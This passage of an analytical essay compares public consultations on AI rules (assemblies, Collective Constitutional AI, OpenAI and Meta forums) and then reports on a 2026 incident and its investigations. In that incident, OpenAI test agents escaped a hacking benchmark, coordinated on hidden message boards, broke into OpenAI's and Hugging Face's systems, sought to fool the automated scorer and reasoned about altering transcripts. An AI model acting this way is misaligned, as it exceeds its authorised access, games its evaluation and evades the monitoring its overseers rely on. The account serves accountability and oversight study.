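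Even a good reply of this kind would come from a government rather than a developer. The Swiss and Belgian panels had no arrangement requiring developers to answer their proposals in writing. Some developers have made promises about public input when they helped run the process.

### Judging and investigating

It may be unfair to fault assemblies for failing to uncover facts, since their organisers mostly ask them to do something else. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that they are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it should accept. They can also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to working out why an AI system failed, because that takes speed and specialist knowledge, and the details may be dangerous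 to share.

This is a sensible division of labour, and courts use a similar one. Jurors are useful even though they don't gather the evidence themselves. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, lawyers spent months getting the emails and diary entries that the jurors saw.

But a jury hears evidence that someone has already forced others to disclose. Xiyue's last task, reviewing whether an institution acted legitimately, also depends on a reliable record of what it did. If an assembly reviewed a developer's decision to release a model, it would need to know what the safety tests had shown and who had seen the results. Without that record, the members would be judging the company's own account. Even the answer to a question of values can depend on evidence. People might accept a small risk in exchange for better medicine but refuse a larger one, and the developer may have the best estimate of how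 large the risk is.

Residents chosen by lottery can investigate if the law gives them the means. Each California county has a civil grand jury, usually made up of 19 residents, whom a court draws from a list of candidates to serve for a year. The jury can inspect local government records and question officials. The bodies it reports on must respond to each finding and recommendation, in most cases within 90 days. Its powers cover local government, not AI companies, and it serves for much longer than three weekends. Still, the example suggests that the Swiss and Belgian members lacked powers and time more than ability.

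To investigate a developer, an assembly would need somebody with legal authority to demand documents on its behalf. A parliamentary committee could convene the assembly and use its own subpoena power. The members would also need technical staff who don't work for the industry, and a say in choosing witnesses, so that they could call a critic or former employee the organisers had overlooked. The timetable would have to change so that members could send a company written questions between sessions and ask about any gaps in its answers at the next one. The four weeks between weekends in Belgium would be long enough for a company to reply if it were required to. Some documents would have to stay confidential for security reasons, and members who read them would need to follow rules much like those that bind a jury.

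Independence from government could make this harder. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes an assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the leading developers and national governments. That would protect it from a host government that wants a particular answer, which Petit and Oleart think happened in Brussels. But only governments and courts can force a company to hand over its records, so a global assembly would have to rely on their powers or on what developers chose to tell it.

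## Alignment assemblies and other public input run with developers

A developer that helps to run a consultation can write the results straight into the rules for its own model. It can also choose the question and decide which answers to use. The Belgian and Swiss panels had no developer ready to act on their proposals.

### The first alignment assemblies

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation in San Francisco, began running what it called alignment assemblies in February 2023. Most took place online. Participants wrote short statements about AI and voted on each other's. For the two assemblies with developers, the organisers recruited samples matched to the US population instead of choosing participants by lottery.

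OpenAI's assembly asked about 1,000 Americans which risks of language models they most wanted companies to measure and reduce. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies*, the ranked list would "inform" model evaluations and release criteria, among other things. A company could arguably keep that promise by reading the list and changing nothing. Anthropic made a firmer commitment to train a model on principles that the public had written, but this covered only one experimental model, and Anthropic kept control of the rules for Claude.

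The organisers gave OpenAI's participants more opening statements to vote on than the participants added themselves, but participants wrote all five of the most popular statements. The organisers also edited or deleted statements that were offensive, irrelevant or impossible to act on. *Alignment Assemblies*, a progress report from that November by the Collective Intelligence Project, quotes a statement of the last kind, that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". A developer can't add that to a list of risks to measure, but it clearly answers a question that many people would have liked OpenAI to ask.

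### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains Claude partly by Constitutional AI, a method in which the developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution. During training, a model picks whichever of two possible responses better fits a principle, and the developer then trains the model to produce more responses like the ones picked. Anthropic's staff wrote the original constitution, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried replacing it with one from the public.

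A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region. The team could not match them on race because the company didn't track it. The team also excluded the people least familiar with the technology, those who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, after a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

The participants learned that their answers would become rules for a chatbot. They then used Polis, an online tool for finding points of agreement in a large group, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how the chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. The team supplied the first 21 statements, seven of which came from ideas in Anthropic's constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

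Moderators cut the statements to 275, mostly by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything off topic. They treated "The AI should report illegal activity" as off topic because the model had no way to report anything. AI agents can now send emails, so the statement would be relevant today.

### The Polis score

The team then had to decide which of the 275 statements the public as a whole supported. To do this, Polis first groups participants with similar opinions. It places people who vote alike close together on a map, and an algorithm divides the map into clusters, in this case two.

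Each statement then gets a score, which is the product of its results in each group. A group's result is the number of people who agreed plus 1, divided by the number who voted plus 2. The extra 1 and 2 set the result at one half before anyone in the group has voted, and keep a few votes from pushing it to 0 or 1.

Suppose that one group has 100 voters and the other has 50.

| Statement | Agree in the larger group | Agree in the smaller group | Agree in total | Score |
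|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 100 | 30 of 50 | 110 of 150 | 81/102 × 31/52 = 0.47 |
| B | 98 of 100 | 15 of 50 | 113 of 150 | 99/102 × 16/52 = 0.30 |

More people agree with statement B, but statement A scores much higher because most of both groups accept it. The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, intended this. Its *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the score should stop a couple of large groups from simply getting their way, and that even one small group can give a statement a low score if its members unite against it.

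The makers also warn that the score depends heavily on how the software groups voters. If it had treated all 150 voters as one group, statement B would have won by 0.75 to 0.73. The score also favours uncontroversial statements. This is reasonable for rules that everyone has to live with, but it means the constitution will cover the most divisive questions least.

Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by score and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's constitution. They wanted the two documents to be similar enough for the same training method to work on both. The last statement included scored 0.723, which takes about 85% agreement in each group if both groups agree at the same rate. A longer constitution would have included ideas with less agreement, so the length of Anthropic's constitution indirectly determined how much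 agreement an idea needed to enter the public's.

Finally, the team merged statements that made the same point and turned them into instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Several people merged the statements separately and then resolved their disagreements, which limits any one person's influence but still leaves the wording to the researchers.

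### What the public's constitution changed

About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity, clear answers and accessibility for people with disabilities. Its principles also tended to describe what a chatbot should do, whereas Anthropic's were more about what to avoid.

The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds. Any consistent difference between the models should therefore come from the constitutions.

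| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo points) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo points) | 0 | 22 |

The first three differences are too small to matter, and the fourth is only just statistically significant. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a lead of 22 points means winning about 53 comparisons in 100. Huang and colleagues label this result harmlessness in their text and harmfulness in their table, but the text suggests that the raters slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution.

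The public's model scored as less biased in all nine categories of a social bias test, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give it enough information. The improvement was comparatively large for disability.

Although Americans had written the constitution, the model trained on it gave answers that matched Americans' political opinions less well than the other model's did, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this happened because participants had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to take a side. It could be more forthcoming on questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

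The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* suggests that the exercise may be one of the first times members of the public have, as a group, intentionally directed a language model's behaviour. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that the constitutions made some difference, mostly in the expected direction. The researchers say several times that they had no direct measure of whether a model followed its constitution. As far as the published steps show, participants also did not see the finished constitution or the model's answers before training ended, so they could not say whether either was what they had meant.

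Anthropic had already published its constitution, and the exercise let anyone see how the document differed from what a sample of Americans wanted. The exercise did not show how reliably Claude followed its rules.

### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

In *Collective Alignment* (2024), a recorded talk, OpenAI product manager Teddy Lee described how the company had also funded 10 outside teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. One team collected difficult example cases for experts to judge, much as courts build up case law. OpenAI then formed a small team to turn public input into model behaviour.

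That work led to a survey on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports on about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. Participants ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices, without having read OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same responses according to the Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time.

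OpenAI presents this as a sign that people largely agree with the Spec. It may be, but the company admits that the model had already learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement could come from that training rather than the Spec's content. It would also help to know how often two participants agreed with each other, since 80% would be more impressive if they agreed 65% of the time than if they agreed 85%.

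The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an AI model turned them into proposed changes, and OpenAI's staff decided which to accept.

One accepted change concerned political persuasion. The old wording, as reproduced in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), allowed "general persuasive political content" unless it exploited someone's characteristics to manipulate them. The new wording allows political content written for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, party or politician. ChatGPT may therefore write a speech in favour of a candidate, but it should still refuse to write a letter that exploits a particular neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

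Many participants wanted to let the model tailor political content. OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale, individualised political targeting, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary. Many also wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI put that off, saying it needed more research and product work first.

OpenAI had a fair reason for rejecting tailored persuasion. Someone ranking four answers to one prompt sees a useful reply to one user and has little reason to think about a campaign sending ten million such messages. But OpenAI chose to ask people about single prompts. If it had also described the danger and asked what they would accept, it would have learned whether they still disagreed with its policy. OpenAI acknowledges that participants did not weigh such trade-offs and that it never showed them the final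 proposals.

OpenAI learned little new about erotica from the survey. The October version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) notes that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first version came out in May 2024.

Still, OpenAI gave the public a better reply than any developer gave the Belgian or Swiss members. It said which requests it was accepting and refusing, and gave reasons that others could dispute. But OpenAI had also set the agenda by picking the prompts. None of the prompts could show how often people were already using ChatGPT to produce targeted political messages, which only OpenAI could estimate.

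### Meta's community forums

Meta's forums involve more discussion than the surveys. They use deliberative polling, in which a sample of people answer a questionnaire, read briefing material, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts, and then answer the questionnaire again. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helps Meta design and run the forums.

In October 2023, Meta's Community Forum was about generative AI. Its 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, discussed principles for chatbots, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. When the results came out the following spring, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) said that Meta was sharing them so that other companies, researchers and governments could benefit as well. A year later the subject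 was AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The forum's two questions were how agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences for users" and how agents and users should interact, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025).

The first of those questions presupposes that agents should be proactive and personalised. Participants could ask for limits, but either way their answers would help a company decide which features to build.

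In November 2025 Meta joined Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash in a forum of 503 people from India and the United States. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* announced the forum as an effort that put everyday people "at the center of decisions about AI agents". The lab's earlier notice, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, said more modestly, and probably more accurately, that the companies would gather feedback on questions the industry was considering.

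When several companies take part, no single one can easily bend the questions towards its own product. All six, however, had an interest in people using agents. The Collective Intelligence Project, which advised the forum, had noticed another difficulty. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* said that companies were already deploying agents and so were making the decisions in practice while others debated them.

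Meta says it will periodically publish how each forum is affecting its decisions. These updates would not be very useful unless Meta named a decision and described what it had planned before the forum and what it did afterwards. Otherwise, the company could list any popular feature as a response to the public.

The forums were also a poor way to learn Meta's existing rules. Members of the public discussed principles for chatbots over a weekend or so in 2023, and others discussed agents in 2024. Most people didn't learn that Meta's internal standards let chatbots hold "sensual" conversations with children until Reuters obtained the document in August 2025. It seems very unlikely that a representative sample of parents would have approved that rule, but they could have objected only if someone had shown it to them.

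### AI agents as stand-ins for people

A forum takes a lot of time, and few people could attend one for every decision a developer makes. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, tested a possible substitute in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. An AI agent interviewed each participant and then argued for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Another AI system, the "policy writer", drafted the group's decision and revised it as the discussion went on.

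In early trials, the simulated people were too agreeable. When asked to write rules for large groups of AI agents, they agreed at the first opportunity in every discussion. The researchers then forced trade-offs by having them divide a budget among four priorities. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limiting government surveillance and requiring consent for the use of personal data.

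The main study compared three arrangements, and 746 people tried all of them.

| Arrangement | How the person took part | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued in person with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Agent as representative | Gave an interview, then an agent argued for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview, then one AI wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that being represented by an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% appears to come from a questionnaire given after each arrangement. On the ten-point scale in the table, the agents closed 0.8 points of a 1.5-point gap, or a little over half. Either way, people liked speaking for themselves best, then being represented by an agent, then the single AI.

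In this study, "direct discussion" meant a discussion between one person and several machines. The study did not include a discussion among several people, like a citizens' assembly. When asked to imagine one, about half of the participants said they would prefer it to being represented by an agent.

Simulations also showed how unequal such representation could be. Across 5,947 discussions, an agent had more influence on the budget if its instructions told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Speaking later and stating preferences in numbers also increased its influence. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on the other four models, and agents based on Mistral Large had less. A person who knew how to instruct an agent, or could afford a better one, might therefore have more influence than someone with the same right to be heard. Four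 out of five participants said they were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate the system.

The researchers suggest that agents might one day discuss private information that a company or government can't readily share with the public. This could help with the problem the Belgian members complained about, since an agent arguing for someone could take a developer's unpublished test results into account. The person would still not know the results and would have to trust the agent to have used them well. In the study with human participants, all the agents ran on Gemini, Google's model. If Google used such a system to decide its own policies, it would be supplying the evidence, the representatives and the writer of the final draft. The study was a proof of concept and did not test agents with confidential information.

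### Tracing public input into a model

To learn whether a consultation changed a model, an outsider has to check that participants said what the developer reports, that the developer changed its rules in response, and that the new rules changed how the model behaves.

The first link is the easiest to check. Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes and the code they used to build the constitution, so anyone can recalculate the scores or try a different cut-off. OpenAI also released its survey data. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) added a dataset of about 15,000 criteria describing what the same participants had wanted from answers to 986 prompts. For a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, for instance, participants wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides.

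Outsiders can use these criteria to score any model's answers, including those of OpenAI's competitors. The scores only roughly predict one person's preferences. When two answers had different scores, a participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores predicted the crowd's overall ranking better, putting about three in four pairs in the right order.

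OpenAI announced its change on political content in August 2025, and the version of the Spec dated 27 October contains it. Anthropic's experiment had a smaller visible effect on a product, amounting to one principle out of a constitution with 95 ideas. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said that it had added a principle from this research to Claude's constitution, encouraging respect for disability rights.

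The third link is much harder to establish. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can lag behind changes to the text. It released tests that others can use to measure the gap. But if ChatGPT writes a persuasive speech for a candidate, that doesn't show that the survey made a difference. ChatGPT might have written the same speech before, since the old wording already allowed general persuasion and the new wording mostly made the permission clearer.

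Anthropic's experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect, because the two models differed only in their constitutions. After a future survey, OpenAI could likewise train one version of a model on the old Spec and another on the revised Spec, and have an outside evaluator compare them. This would be expensive for a large model, but a small one might be enough to show whether a change in wording has any effect.

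### The organisers' answer to the charge of window dressing

Critics can fairly say that these exercises let a company look democratic while it keeps control of every decision. Petit and Oleart made much the same complaint about the Belgian panel, even though that case involved an elected government rather than a company.

The Collective Intelligence Project conceded in 2023 that most public input processes of this kind, including its own, were advisory, relied on voluntary commitments and "create little accountability". It argued that getting developers used to public participation mattered at least as much as waiting for a perfect process. It expected the methods to improve with practice and aimed to make them essential to how companies develop AI. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how to use democratic input, but that "the commitment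 is very real".

In the 2024 talk, Lee was frank about OpenAI's motives for listening to the public. He said that no small group could be trusted always to choose well for the rest of humanity, and that public input could also keep OpenAI's models from provoking harsher legislation and help it sell to people in other countries. These commercial motives don't prove the critics right, because a company can have them and still listen. They do suggest that a company will more easily accept requests that help its sales, such as better answers in Hindi, than requests that hurt them, such as delaying a model.

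The record since 2023 supports part of the organisers' case. Developers have kept running these exercises, published more of the data and, in OpenAI's case, explained some refusals. They have been much slower to give up control. In 2024 Lee's team was building a system to feed public input into OpenAI's models, but in March 2026 OpenAI said its own staff still approved the final changes to the Spec.

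Anthropic's experiment shows that a developer can commit itself a little more firmly to following public input. The team fixed a rule for choosing statements and trained the model on all those that met it, including principles that Anthropic's staff had not thought of. A developer could make a similar commitment for a product by publishing the rule before anyone votes and promising to adopt every statement that passes or explain in writing why it won't. It would probably want exceptions for safety and the law. Participants could then compare the winning statements with the next version of the product's rules and see which were missing.

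## What different questioners learned about the 2026 Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, hundreds of AI agents escaped the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the online library of open-source AI. Over the next ten weeks, reporters, legislators, state attorneys general, outside investigators and an advocacy group's lawyers all looked into it. Because they were asking about the same events at the same company, their results are easier to compare than, for example, those of a podcast interview and a copyright lawsuit.

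### From the first notice to OpenAI's report

Hugging Face, the victim, made the first disclosure on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had got into part of the company's infrastructure. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and had told law enforcement. It could learn this much without anyone's cooperation because the evidence was on its own servers, but the log didn't show whose model was responsible.

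OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, and had been taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI also said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which makes it sound as if the company caught the problem quickly.

The notice gave no date for the discovery. A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cited people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told Reuters on the record that the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI later said it detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The sentence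 in the notice was true but misleading, and readers learned the timing because insiders talked to reporters.

On 28 July OpenAI added seven bullet points to its notice, while Hugging Face published a 23-page account (Fortune, 2026). In one bullet point OpenAI disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, which it did not name. Reporters still found an affected company, Modal Labs. Its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that OpenAI's model had exploited vulnerable code written by one of Modal's customers (Common Dreams, *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm*).

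OpenAI staff revealed more on 5 August at Black Hat, a computer security conference. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been leaving each other messages inside OpenAI's systems for months. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems before Hugging Face's, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had shut down the agents' message board in early July, but they set up another within days. On 10 August The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice the agents' collusion.

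In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI disclosed that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system, and OpenAI took the system offline. The tests started again on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's explanation is that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board at the time.

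These are probably the most damaging facts published about OpenAI's conduct, and OpenAI published them itself. It had promised a report by 29 July, before House Democrats sent their questions, so their letter can't have prompted it. But by August Hugging Face had published its own timeline and insiders were talking to Reuters, so a report that left out the missed warnings might soon have been contradicted.

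Legislators did most of their work later. Representative Greg Casar led the House Democrats' letter in August, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley each wrote to OpenAI in September. Hawley then chaired a hearing, a day after the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued the company.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent system had broken into its infrastructure |
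| 21 July | OpenAI, in a notice | The agents were OpenAI's and had been taking a hacking test |
| 24 July | Reuters, from insiders | OpenAI had noticed only after the attack was over |
| 28 July | OpenAI, in an update | The agents had used four accounts on four other services |
| Late July | Reuters, from Modal Labs | Modal was affected too |
| 5 August | OpenAI, at Black Hat | The agents had exchanged messages for months and had first broken into OpenAI's own systems |
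| 10 August | House Democrats | 23 questions and a demand for the logs |
| 26 August | OpenAI, in its report | Staff had seen warning signs in May, June and early July, and testing had continued |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and about 700 had joined the attack |
| By 9 September | Outside researchers, cited by Blumenthal | Agents had left nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website |
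| 9 September | Hawley | 16 questions and a demand for records |
| 29 September | LASST | An allegation that OpenAI had broken California's computer-access law |
| 30 September | Hawley's subcommittee | Altman had declined to testify |

### Six days inside OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders study what its agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out their findings and the conditions they worked under. The plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice in August, making six days in all.

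The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed. The investigators found that it had. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and an agent with an impossible task tends to look for ways to cheat. That finding is useful to anyone who runs such tests, but the answer to this question was also the most likely of the seven to make OpenAI look better.

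The agreement left out METR's proposals to ask whether an incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The parties also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. The three could therefore learn much about what the agents did, but not why OpenAI had failed to stop them.

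OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read was from 7 July or later. What the internal team saw in May was too early to be included. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July were within the period, but none of the seven questions covered how OpenAI handled them. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their job. The only other outside check OpenAI mentions is by advisers it engaged, including the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI's account of the missed warnings is therefore specific and new, but hard for the public to check. It is believable mainly because a company has little reason to invent evidence against itself.

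The investigators got better data as they went on. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted in a draft that this collection was incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages from the board at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. A senator reading a company's written answer has no comparable way to find out what is missing.

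They could tell from this material that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

They also corrected the accepted account of the motive. According to the transcripts, the agents were mostly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, so hiding the test's answers better might not have helped prevent the break-in. OpenAI's July notice had described agents trying to get hold of the solutions, and state attorneys general repeated this on 4 August, in a letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) that described an attempt to steal an answer key.

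The investigators had far more text than three people could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. It wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had lied to them. They also could not run experiments on the other model, which was unreleased and accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access to that model either.

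OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. It could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues had quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times in a private version for the company. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they point out. They also changed the emphasis and tone of some passages after the company commented.

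### Objections to the terms

The two reports of 26 August drew criticism for what they left out. By 1 September, according to Fortune (2026), commentators were asking why the investigators had only six days and could look only at the attack on Hugging Face. *The New York Times* reported on the terms of the investigation on 3 September. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), the newspaper found that OpenAI had dictated those terms and let the investigators see data from only a single week of the operation. The official period was 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts came from 7 to 13 July, so "a single week" fairly describes what the investigators saw.

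Casar (2026) complained to Altman that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was not the same as releasing the logs to the public. Hawley wrote that the investigators "had limited visibility into the circumstances leading to the attack and its aftermath", as CyberScoop reported. The agreement supports his claim, because it excluded most of both. He also accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details", according to the Deccan Chronicle. This seems to contradict the investigators' statement about redactions, but he may have meant the redactions they had pointed out, such as the details about the unreleased model.

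As part of their defence, the investigators say in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and that they knew their report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They admit that these concerns affected some drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but stand by their substantive conclusions. They also praise OpenAI's staff for answering questions and collecting data during an unusually busy period, and think the exercise sets "an excellent precedent".

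It is good that they admitted this, but readers can't tell which passages would have been harsher if METR had not needed OpenAI's goodwill. Still, the report was not gentle. It showed that the attack was much bigger than most people had realised. OpenAI also responded when the investigators complained about gaps in the data. But its cooperation could not make up for the excluded questions. With another six days at the company, the three might have refined their count of agents, but they would still have had no mandate to ask who let the tests continue.

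On 16 November OpenAI made further arrangements for outside access, signing agreements with four assessors for a first phase of evaluations inside the company. The assessors include METR and Apollo Research, another group that tests AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same level of access as employees.

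### What OpenAI told Congress

A Republican and a Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee asked OpenAI for a briefing at the end of July, according to the committee's Democrats. Companies usually give such briefings in private, so the members could learn a lot without the public hearing any of it.

The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) made the letter of 10 August public from the start, with the names of all 29 signatories. The signatories sent Altman 23 numbered questions, many in several parts, and asked him to publish the logs by 24 August. As members of the minority, they could not compel a reply, so Casar asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to arrange hearings with the chief executives under oath. Johnson had met Altman in Washington in June and called the meeting productive, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*.

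Several of the questions followed up on press coverage. Reuters had reported that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests, so the members asked OpenAI to describe each case. Altman had told the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that OpenAI "paused training" after it detected the incident, and the members asked whether he meant all models or only the prototype. This was a good follow-up because "paused training" could describe anything from one deactivated model to a halt across the company. OpenAI later specified that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its most advanced models until it had done more security work, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

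Other questions were less promising. The members asked Altman to commit to guardrails that would "guarantee an incident like this does not happen again". No engineer could honestly give that guarantee, and a company could easily respond with a general statement that it takes safety seriously.

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late and without the logs. In much of the reply, it referred to the Black Hat talk, its own blog post, the METR and Redwood report, and reports by Hugging Face and JFrog, a software company whose product the agents had exploited. These sources answered some of the questions, including when the attack began and whether Hugging Face had noticed it before OpenAI did. OpenAI also wrote that it was building automated shutdown for agents that misbehave. For now, staff pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This is a specific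 commitment, but as The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) pointed out, the company had already described the work in public.

Casar wrote back on 2 September with a list of what was still missing:

- how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission during training or testing
- how many times in the past year a model inside the company had exceeded its authorised limits, and how many of these events OpenAI had disclosed
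- what had happened in the reported cases of disconnected monitoring
- how OpenAI had classified the models under its own safety framework, and whether the required safeguards were in place
- whether it had shared information about the incident with law enforcement or any government agency
- the exact prompt and scoring incentives that the agents had received
- what had become of the data and credentials they took

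Most of these are totals or records that only OpenAI has. An insider might tell a reporter about one more escape, and METR and Redwood could count the agents in the July attack, but none of them could find out how often such things had happened in a year. The letter therefore mainly produced a public list of questions that OpenAI had not answered. Casar had sent Anthropic a similar letter about its own security lapses, and Anthropic also withheld its logs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

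Casar's second letter was sharper than his first, partly because he now had two long reports to draw on, but it wasn't always accurate. He wrote that agents had tried to alter transcript logs "to avoid detection". Wijk and colleagues had reported only that, in the cases they saw, whenever agents reasoned about tampering with their transcripts, they aimed to trick the automated scorer, not the people running the test. Such an error gives the company an easy point to correct in its reply.

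Blumenthal's letter of 9 September included a finding that was in neither report. Outside researchers had discovered nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, left over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about this by June and had cut off the agents' access. The researchers had not needed OpenAI's permission, because the posts were on the open web, and no agreement limited which weeks they could examine. But an agent's description of itself is weak evidence of where it came from, and OpenAI's internal records could establish whether the agents were its own. Blumenthal asked OpenAI to list every website its agents had used to coordinate and to say whether it had given METR and Redwood the data about the German one.

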